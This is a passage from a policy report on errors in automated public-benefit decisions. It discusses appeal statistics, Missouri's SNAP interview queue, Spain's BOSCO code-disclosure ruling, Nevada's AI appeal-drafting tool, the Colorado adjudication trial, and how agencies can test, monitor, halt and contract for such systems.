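JUSTICE infers that many of the other 420,000 had wrong decisions too. The 67% can't simply be applied to them, because people with strong cases are more likely to carry on. But if only one in five of them would have won, 84,000 people gave up money they were owed.

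DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* (2026) reports that 34% of completed reconsiderations of first decisions on Personal Independence Payment (PIP) led to an appeal, and that tribunals overturned 3% of all first decisions. The 3% is small mainly because so few cases reach a tribunal, so it doesn't prove that the system works. When claimants appealed against a review of an existing award, DWP changed the decision in their favour before the hearing 45% of the time. Benefits and Work's *Almost 100,000 wait for appeal as success rates fall* reports that claimants won 58% of appeals across all benefits in one recent quarter, ranging from 64% for PIP to 42% for an older sickness benefit.

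A claimant can win an appeal even if the first decision was careful, because the tribunal hears the claimant in person and may see a medical report that DWP never had. Still, many decisions are corrected only on appeal. *The cost of not getting Personal Independent Payment decisions right* (2024) estimates that DWP spent £23–29 million processing the 59,400 claims from 2019/20 in which claimants won at the appeal stage, or roughly £390 to £490 each.

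Americans in Medicaid managed care plans appeal even less often. They appealed about 11% of the plans' refusals to authorise treatment in 2019, according to a 2023 report by the inspector general of the US health department. The plans reversed about 36% of the appealed refusals. These decisions concerned treatment, not eligibility for Medicaid, so the rates are not directly comparable with Britain's.

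Suppose a new system wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If 300 ask for a second look and the office corrects 60 of those decisions, 240 people still have the wrong one. If 34% of them appeal, as in Britain, that is 82 people. Even if all of them win, the agency has corrected 142 errors and left 858. A manager who judged the software by the number of reversals would count only about one in seven of its wrongful refusals.

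Appeals are also a poor way to detect a repeated error, because each judge sees one family's file. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw similarly argued that in US disability insurance, burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of the agency's mistakes, so fairness depends on how the agency manages all its decisions.

### Refused for missing an interview

*Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) applies Mashaw's argument to applicants whom an office refuses before looking at their circumstances. Missouri told SNAP applicants to phone a call centre for the required interview and refused those who had not completed it within 30 days. About half of the state's refusals in 2023 happened this way. Callers hung up on 32% of calls that reached the interview queue, and one plaintiff had dialled ten times in three days. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, a federal judge held that the state had violated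 due process.

The unfairness came from the queue. No rule in the system was wrong, and a notice giving "interview not completed" as the reason would have been true. Daw and colleagues used call records that the state disclosed in court to work out how the queue grew.

At one centre, 52 staff handled calls that lasted 22 minutes on average, and people who got through had waited nearly two hours. The centre received about 2,930 calls a day, but the researchers estimate that only about 620 came from new applicants. The rest came from people who had hung up and tried again, who still had to finish an application, or whose benefit was due for renewal. A standard staffing formula, which federal guidance mentions, assumes that callers who hang up never ring back. By that formula, the centre needed 125 staff to bring the average wait below a minute, but it needed 194 once repeat calls were counted.

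These figures are rough. The model's estimates of how long callers to this centre wait for an answer were typically off by 27 minutes. But it is clear enough that callers who give up today make tomorrow's queue longer, and a plan that ignores them will leave the office short of staff.

The state had estimated that it was short of at least 150 staff. In the model, 50 extra staff would achieve the same waiting times if calls also took half as long. Software that fills in known facts before the interview might help shorten calls. But a rushed interviewer can miss a deduction, and the household then gets too little every month. Daw and colleagues also cite a field experiment in Los Angeles that raised approvals by 6% by letting applicants ring for an interview when it suited them.

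An office could prevent some of these refusals right away. Before refusing someone for a missed interview, it could search its call log for her number and ring her back if she has been trying to get through.

### Paying while someone looks again

The man in San Diego asked for a hearing six days after the date of the county's notice, and the county kept paying him until the decision. California calls this Aid Paid Pending. SNAP households across the US can usually keep their benefit while they wait for a decision if they ask for a hearing before the cut takes effect and their certification period has not run out.

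Continued payment protects people from losing rent money over a mistake, but they may have to repay the difference if they lose the appeal. If the cook kept her $598 during a three-month appeal and then lost, she would owe $486, which would take 11 months to repay at the usual deduction of 10% from the reduced benefit of $436. The notice should tell her how much she could owe so that she can decide whether to keep the full payment. Continued payment can't help the warehouse worker, a new applicant with no benefit to continue. Only a fast review can give her similar protection, so refusals based on unconfirmed facts should go to the front of the review queue.

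The person who reconsiders a decision should work in the order suggested earlier for reviewers of flagged files. She starts from the claimant's papers, without seeing a risk score or the first officer's calculation, and compares her result with the first officer's only at the end. Where they differ, the trace will usually show why. She also needs a lawyer she can refer suspect rules to, because applying a faulty rule to the correct facts again will produce the same wrong answer.

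Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, write that reviewers need training, time and the power to overturn a decision. They concede that research has not established which form of human oversight works best in benefits. The PIP figures suggest that review inside the same department is not enough by itself, since two-thirds of the appeals decided at a hearing overturned decisions that DWP's own reviewers had already confirmed.

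Someone must also be able to explain the system at the hearing. De Liban told Axios that Arkansas had nobody on staff who could explain how its care-hours algorithm worked until more than a year and a half after the state began using it.

### Spain's BOSCO ruling

Low-income households in Spain can get an electricity discount called the *bono social*. The electricity company enters the applicant's details in a government program called BOSCO, which checks them against official records and returns a green or red flag. The company has to follow the result. Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Spanish Supreme Court's judgment on the program, describes the result as coming without reasons. BOSCO is meant to translate the regulations into code and contains no statistical model.

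Civio, a nonprofit that monitors public institutions, asked for BOSCO's source code in 2018. The transparency council gave it the technical documents and test results but not the code. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* says that in 2019 the group reported errors in BOSCO that kept eligible people from the discount. Civio told the court that the program had wrongly refused widows and had asked large families for a form of consent that the rules did not require.

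The government argued that the code was its intellectual property and that publishing it would help attackers reach tax records and the details of victims of domestic violence. Two courts agreed. One of them added that judges could still review each decision, whatever software had produced it. That review is of little help to someone who has only a red flag, since she doesn't know which condition she failed.

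In September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the code. Civio (2025) sets out the main grounds. The program makes the decision itself and gives no reasons, and one mistake can have a "multiplier effect", denying thousands of people at once. The state owned the software and was not selling it, so disclosure would do little harm to its intellectual property. The court accepted that disclosure can create security risks but held that designers can generally foresee them, and that outside scrutiny may expose weaknesses that officials can then fix. The code also contains no applicants' data.

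Other agencies may not have changed their practice. Vink (2026), in *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, reports that Civio was preparing new requests about algorithms in social security and the public employment service, and expected to have to challenge administrations that refused.

The ruling helps groups with programmers and lawyers more than it helps individual applicants, who need their letters to give the reason for the decision. With published code, a group like Civio can compare each condition with the regulation and find the faulty line before thousands of people have to appeal one by one. But the code won't show that a decision relied on an out-of-date tax record.

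### One error, many files

When a claimant wins an appeal, the agency usually corrects her file and closes it. It should first record what caused the error. If the tribunal had new medical evidence, the error may have affected only her, but if software misread a document or a rule was wrong, it has probably affected other people too.

In the warehouse worker's case, staff would search for every application in which software inferred the pay frequency and nobody confirmed it. Suppose there are 6,000. Comparing each with the payslip dates takes three minutes, or $2 of staff time, so the search costs $12,000. If 3% contain the same mistake, staff would find 180 affected households. If each had lost $408 a month for six months, the office would owe them about $440,000 in total, though perhaps only a few had appealed.

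The search has to include people the office refused, who are easy to overlook because they receive no payments. It also depends on records of which model version read each document, which facts it inferred and which version of the rule applied, and many systems don't keep these. When a rule caused the error, the engine can recalculate the old cases as described earlier, without anyone rereading the files.

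Agencies should repay people without requiring an application. Federal SNAP rules already require a state that discovers it has underpaid a household to restore the money automatically, but for no more than 12 months back. If an error goes unnoticed for 15 months, each household underpaid throughout permanently loses three months of the money it was owed. Australia refunded Robodebt payments only after claimants had sued, and Axios reports that in the US, people whom a state wrongly refused benefits can wait months for compensation even after they regain eligibility. One cause of the delay is that vendors treat the workings of their systems as proprietary, which makes errors harder to trace.

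### A model that drafts the appeal ruling

Appeals are slow, and Nevada has tried to speed up its unemployment appeals with a language model. Its backlog grew huge during the pandemic but has since shrunk. In August 2024 state officials approved a contract with Google for a tool that reviews the evidence from a hearing, checks it against the law and drafts a ruling. The state employee who conducts the hearing, called a referee, must approve the ruling.

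In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), officials described the process as four times quicker with the AI tool. That figure can't have come from ordinary use. In March 2026 the tool was still weeks from launch because it had been less accurate than hoped, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. In tests on old appeals, it had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and had not gathered information from all the documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said staff had fixed both faults. The state has since put the $2.6 million tool into use, and claimants cannot opt out, according to *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent.

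Officials told The Nevada Independent that the tool can produce a ruling in five minutes and that human review adds 10 to 30 minutes. A referee working alone takes from 10 minutes to several hours. The tool therefore saves no time on the simplest appeals and saves the most on complicated ones, where a referee most needs to read the evidence closely.

The contract requires 90% of draft rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers. At that rate, 100 of every 1,000 drafts would be wrong. If referees approved a fifth of those, 20 people or employers would lose appeals they should have won. Referees working alone also make mistakes, and the state could measure how many by having a second referee decide a sample of the same old appeals. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether referees make more or fewer mistakes when they review drafts than when they work alone.

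The order of work matters more than the referee's signature here too. A referee who reads a finished ruling first will then check the evidence for anything that contradicts it. She could instead write down her findings on the disputed facts and the outcome as soon as the hearing ends, and then have the model draft the text around them. If the draft reaches a different result, she rereads the file. This would save less time on long cases than Nevada hopes, but the model could still find the citations and write most of the text.

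## Testing, monitoring and stopping a system

Nevada staff ran the state's appeals tool on old appeals before anyone's claim depended on it, and found that it cited the wrong law. An agency can test a system in four stages, putting more claimants at risk as it goes. It first runs the system on past cases whose correct outcomes it knows, then alongside caseworkers without letting the output affect decisions. Next it runs a small randomised pilot, and finally it expands use in steps.

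### Past cases and silent running

About one in six SNAP refusals and cut-offs in 2023 was wrong, so a model that matched every decision in closed files would repeat those mistakes. Two experienced workers should separately decide each test case again from the original papers, and a third should settle any disagreement. The test set should include refusals as well as approvals, bad photographs, several languages and some decisions that claimants overturned on appeal. The vendor shouldn't see the cases beforehand, because its developers could adjust the system to fit them.

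In silent running, the system processes live applications as they arrive, but stores its answers where caseworkers can't see them. The office decides and pays as before. This exposes faults that don't show up in tests on old files, such as errors caused by a new form or a limit that changed in October.

Suppose the system and the caseworkers disagree on 700 of 10,000 applications. A senior reviewer examines those 700 without knowing which answer came from the system, and finds the system right in 380, the caseworker right in 300 and both wrong in 20. She also checks 300 of the 9,300 cases where they agreed and finds three wrong, which suggests about 93 shared errors among the 9,300. The system was therefore wrong in about 4.1% of all cases and the caseworkers in about 4.9%. The office should correct every wrongful refusal she finds, since these decisions affect real families.

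Arkansas skipped this stage when it changed how it set home-care hours. De Liban told Axios that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be. If nurses had asked the new questions for a few months while the old hours stayed in force, officials would have seen that almost half of the people in the programme would lose care.

### How many cases a test needs

A vendor may report that its system got all 300 test cases right. If the true error rate is p, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. A perfect score on 300 cases therefore can't rule out an error rate of about 1%, which would mean 10,000 wrong decisions in a state that makes a million.

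Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error, by the same 3/n rule that applied to payslip fields. If the agency finds one error, it needs about 4,700 cases in total to support the same claim, and if it finds three, it needs about 7,800. If two workers each spent an hour on every case, checking 3,000 cases would cost $240,000 at $40 an hour.

A large test can still include too few people from a small group. If 5% of the 3,000 applicants speak Vietnamese, the test includes only 150 Vietnamese speakers, and even if it finds no errors in their cases, the error rate for that group could still be 2%. The agency should oversample small groups. It should also draw cases from many offices, because results on 3,000 documents from one good scanner are weak evidence of how the system handles photographs taken on old phones.

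Comparing a system's error rate with that of staff also requires a large sample. If caseworkers are wrong in 6% of decisions and the system in 4%, the agency needs about 1,900 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect an improvement from 6% to 5%, it needs about 8,100 in each. A pilot with 200 decisions in each group that finds "no significant difference" therefore provides almost no evidence about safety.

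### The Colorado trial

The unemployment insurance trial in Colorado, mentioned earlier, is a good model for testing a tool that helps staff. Magesh and colleagues built the tool with the state and the US Department of Labor. When a worker and an employer disagreed about why a job had ended, one language model suggested topics to follow up. A second drafted editable questions on the topics the adjudicator chose.

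Eight adjudicators worked on 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs. Four adjudicators handled each claim, two with the tool and two without it. Each adjudicator handled ten claims a week and alternated between working with and without the tool, with the starting condition chosen at random. This design compares each adjudicator's work with the tool to her own work without it, which matters when adjudicators differ as much as these did. The study produced 788 drafts instead of the planned 800 because one adjudicator was promoted partway through.

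Six quality reviewers then made 1,598 comparisons, each between two questionnaires for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them. In the table, p is the chance of seeing a preference at least this strong if the reviewers had none.

| Comparison | Pairs | What reviewers preferred | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone against the questionnaire the office originally sent | 90 | The model's in 54%, the original in 31% | 0.1 |
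| Adjudicator without the tool against the original | 105 | The adjudicator's in 56%, the original in 26% | 0.001 |
| Adjudicator with the tool against adjudicator without it | 750 | No clear preference | 0.37 |
| Adjudicator with the tool against the model alone | 202 | The adjudicator's | Below 0.001 |

The first comparison favours the tool, although it includes only 90 pairs and the result isn't significant at the usual 0.05 level. But adjudicators without a tool beat the old questionnaires by at least as much.

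Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations. Managers had helped select the eight adjudicators, who may have been better than average. The adjudicators also had no backlog, and the trial's screen put all the relevant facts in one place. Or they may have taken more care because they knew they were being studied (a Hawthorne effect). In all three cases the old files are a poor baseline, because the people or the working conditions differed.

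If the model alone roughly matches an experienced adjudicator working without pressure, it could help an office that has a backlog of claims and is hiring beginners, as Magesh and colleagues suggest. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test beginners or a backlog.

The adjudicators' opinions would also have misled the agency. All eight rated the tool very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Half believed it saved time, but the measured saving averaged four seconds a questionnaire and was not statistically significant (p = 0.8). The tool seemed to speed up claims that were already quick, while on complicated ones adjudicators seemed to spend the time they gained on editing. Their questionnaires also grew from an average of 3.8 questions to 4.3, which would have given claimants and employers more to answer.

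The most promising result concerns two adjudicators who said the tool often helped them find topics they might have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred their colleagues' drafts to theirs when the adjudicators worked without the tool, but not when they used it. A claimant's result should not depend on who handles her file, so more consistent drafts would be valuable even if their average quality stayed the same. But the finding rests on only two people, whom the researchers grouped by a survey answer rather than by experience. A later trial would have to define such a group in advance.

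Adjudicators showed little sign of automation bias. They sent the model's draft unchanged 22% of the time, and their edits improved the drafts. They might become less careful after a year of daily use.

The trial used small models because the state's claims data could not leave its secure systems. The team trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a freely downloadable Meta model from 2024, on 46,000 examples. A current model might well save time or write better questions. None of the questionnaires went to a claimant, so the trial can't show whether better questions lead to more correct decisions, fewer rounds of letters or fewer appeals.

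### From a live pilot to the whole caseload

Only live cases can answer those questions. In a randomised pilot, the office randomly assigns each new application to staff with or without the tool, then has auditors re-decide a sample from both groups. Amsterdam's pilot on real applications exposed a bias that past data had not. Amanda Renteria, who heads the civic technology group Code for America, told Axios that states should try a programme in small counties first and watch for sharp drops in eligibility. The state should choose those counties at random, because counties that volunteer tend to have the most enthusiastic managers.

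Britain's Child Benefit checks show that a bad rollout can follow a sound pilot. The National Audit Office found that HMRC agreed at an operational level to drop the upfront payroll check and lengthen the letter without a formal risk assessment. It also found that no single senior official was responsible for the scheme. The board that had approved the rollout based on the pilot did not require HMRC to report such changes.

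A pilot provides evidence only about the version tested. If anyone changes the model, the data, the letter or the staff who do the checks, the system should go back at least one stage. HMRC's restart in March 2026 was more careful than its start in August 2025. It opened at most 50 new cases a week at first, with extra quality checks and follow-up calls to claimants, and moved to 100 a week in the second half of April. If HMRC had opened only 50 cases a week from August 2025, about 500 families would have gone through the faulty process in ten weeks, instead of 23,794.

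### What to measure once a system is running

Michigan reported how many SNAP cases its AI tool had read and how many dollars of potential errors it had caught. Those figures measure activity. An agency needs at least these:

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | Auditors decide a random sample of refusals, cuts and closures again |
| Payment errors | Overpayments and underpayments, reported separately |
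| Delay | Days from application to first payment, and days to restore a payment stopped by mistake |
| Withdrawals | Applications that people abandon, and cases closed for missing papers |
| Overrides | How often staff reject the system's output, and how many planted errors they catch |
| Appeals | Appeals lodged, conceded and won, for every 1,000 adverse decisions |

The agency should break each figure down by language, disability, type of income and type of document. According to Michigan Public, the ACLU of Michigan's lawyer asked about complicated applications and applicants who use English as a second language. An overall average would not show the results for either.

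Delay should be measured separately from accuracy, because an error that is later corrected can still do months of harm. *'I just wanted to give up'* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) reports that Marie Noon, who lives in Michigan, qualified for Medicaid but lost out in 2025 because of an error in the state's benefits system, which the state reversed only after months of pushback. Her case might appear as a correct decision in a yearly accuracy table. HMRC couldn't tell its auditors how long it took on average to restore a stopped payment, because its measures were mostly about compliance. It pointed instead to the low number of complaints, which is weak reassurance when many people never complain.

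### Auditing closed cases, including refusals

The best source for most of these measures is a random audit of closed cases. Auditors for SNAP's payment error rate already re-examine the file, interview the household again and collect new information, as Chohlas-Wood describes, but their sample leaves out the families an office refused. Unemployment insurance has a broader audit, in which federal and state teams review a random set of eligibility decisions every quarter.

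Refusals are usually the smaller group, so the agency should sample them more heavily. If it makes 80,000 approvals and 20,000 refusals a year, a simple random sample of 600 decisions would include about 120 refusals. If auditors found 17% of those refusals wrong, the true error rate for refusals could be from about 10% to 24%. With a sample of 300 approvals and 300 refusals, the same error rate among the sampled refusals would narrow that range to about 13% to 21%.

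The agency then has to weight the results by each group's share of all decisions. If 4% of the approvals and 17% of the refusals are wrong, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 17%, or 6.6%. The unweighted rate would be 10.5%, which is too high because refusals make up half the sample but only 20% of decisions.

Auditors have to talk to the people the office refused. The file of someone who missed an interview may hold almost no facts about her income, so an auditor who read only the file would pass the refusal as correct. The sample should also include people who withdrew and cases the office closed because nobody replied. Auditors should reach their own answer before they see the system's.

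Audits take weeks, so the agency also needs a quicker way to detect when a model changes without warning. It can run the same 1,000 test cases through the system every week and count how many benefit amounts or eligibility answers differ from the week before. Before launch, the agency should run the set several times to learn how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

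Before launching a system, officials should write down the limits at which they would stop it. At that point they don't know which limits it will break, and officials who have spent two years on a system tend to find reasons to keep it running. The figures below are examples for a state that audits 200 adverse decisions a week, in a programme where caseworkers alone get about 5% of such decisions wrong.

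| What the agency finds | Limit | Immediate action |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals, cuts or closures in the weekly audit | 20 of 200 | Halt the system |
| Refusals, compared with a random group handled without the system | 3 percentage points higher over a month | Stop adding cases and audit the extra refusals |
| Error rate for one language or group | Twice the overall rate, in at least 100 cases | Send that group's cases to caseworkers |
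| Changed answers in the weekly test set | 10 more than the normal variation | Halt until the agency has retested |
| Time to restore a payment stopped by mistake | Median above five working days | Make no new suspensions |

The first limit, 20 errors in a weekly sample of 200, balances quick detection against false alarms. If the system is no worse than the caseworkers, it would reach this limit by chance only about once in seven years. If its error rate doubles to 10%, the agency has a 53% chance of halting it in the first week and about a 90% chance within three weeks. A limit of 15 would detect the increase faster, but would halt a system that is no worse than the caseworkers about every three months.

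One named official should have the power to halt the system, with a deputy available every working day. Neither should be a manager whose job depends on the launch. Local supervisors should be able to stop the system in their own offices without asking permission. Restarting it should require a written explanation of what caused the stoppage, a repeat of the tests and the signature of someone outside the project.

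A halt also needs conditions for ending it. In March 2025 the US Small Business Administration paused all its AI use to review whether it complied with new executive orders. Congress's audit office, GAO, found that in April 2026 the agency was still revising its policies and the pause remained in force, except for seven pilot or pre-pilot projects.

When the system stops, the cases inside it need somewhere to go:

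- Undecided applications go to caseworkers in order of their legal deadline, starting with SNAP's seven-day cases.
- Cuts and refusals that have not taken effect wait until a person has decided them, and current recipients keep their benefits. Staff also pull any letters still in the print queue.
- Adverse decisions that the faulty version has already influenced get a fresh review. If the fault could have caused a cut, the agency restores the payment first.
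- Approvals stand unless a person finds an error.

This plan depends on having staff to carry it out. If a system handles 1,000 cases a day and a caseworker needs half an hour for each, replacing it takes about 70 people. In October 2026, an IT official at USDA called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency without enough people to check a system's output can't take over its work, and its managers will know that when they have to decide whether to halt it. The agency should expand the system no further than its staff could cover, and switch it off for a day every few months to test whether they can.

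Under a general US government rule, federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the budget office's safeguards for high-impact AI, described earlier, or stop using it. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance record for 90 uses and withdrew or retired four.

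The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy instead reclassified tools as not high-impact, which exempted those tools from the safeguards. Energy's two were general office assistants, so the new label may be fair. Five departments, including Health and Human Services, which oversees Medicaid, neither answered FedScoop nor posted an updated inventory. Without an outside check, the deadline evidently worked only for agencies that were willing to comply.

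### What the contract has to allow

An agency that rents its system can test and stop it only as far as the contract permits. In late September 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, issued a standard clause for AI purchases (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause lets the government run its own automated tests on a language model and suspend its use at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor dealt with performance problems. The issued clause also requires the vendor to report within seven days any material change that makes the model more biased, less safe or less accurate.

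For benefits, seven days is too long. An office that decides 1,000 cases a day would have made about 5,000 decisions with the altered model before it heard. The vendor also has to notice the harm, and it may never have tested the model on handwritten rent receipts. A change that improves the average can still make those worse. The clause is written for federal buyers, so a state would normally have to negotiate its own terms:

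- Updates. The vendor names the exact model version and changes nothing without, say, 60 days' notice. The old version stays available until the new one has passed the agency's tests.
- Logs. The agency owns a record of every input, output, model version and staff correction, in a format it can read without the vendor's software. It keeps them for as long as it could reclaim money or a claimant could challenge a decision.
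- Test access. The agency can run its own cases at any time without telling the vendor, let outside experts do the same, and publish the results.
- Halting. The agency can stop at once and owes no penalty. The vendor's fee doesn't depend on how many errors it flags or how much money the agency saves.
- Explanation. The vendor supplies someone who can explain the system at a hearing, and cannot use trade secrecy to withhold from a claimant how it reached a result in her case.
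- Incidents. The vendor reports a serious fault within a day or two and preserves the evidence. An earlier draft of the federal clause set a limit of 72 hours, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

Stopping a system also costs money. When the government ends a contract for cause, the federal clause caps what the vendor owes towards decommissioning at 25% of the affected order. A state that accepts a similar cap should budget for the rest before signing, or the expense will become an argument for keeping a faulty system.

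Because Colorado ran the models on its own systems, no vendor could change them overnight. This approach requires staff who can maintain the models, and the agency may have to settle for weaker ones.

Agencies could also learn from one another's contracts, but there is little sign that federal agencies do. *GAO Says Agencies Should Reflect On AI Procurements* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports GAO's finding that federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024 without systematically collecting lessons from what they had bought. If a state published its test results, the times it stopped a system and the contract terms it failed to get, other states would not have to pay to learn the same things.
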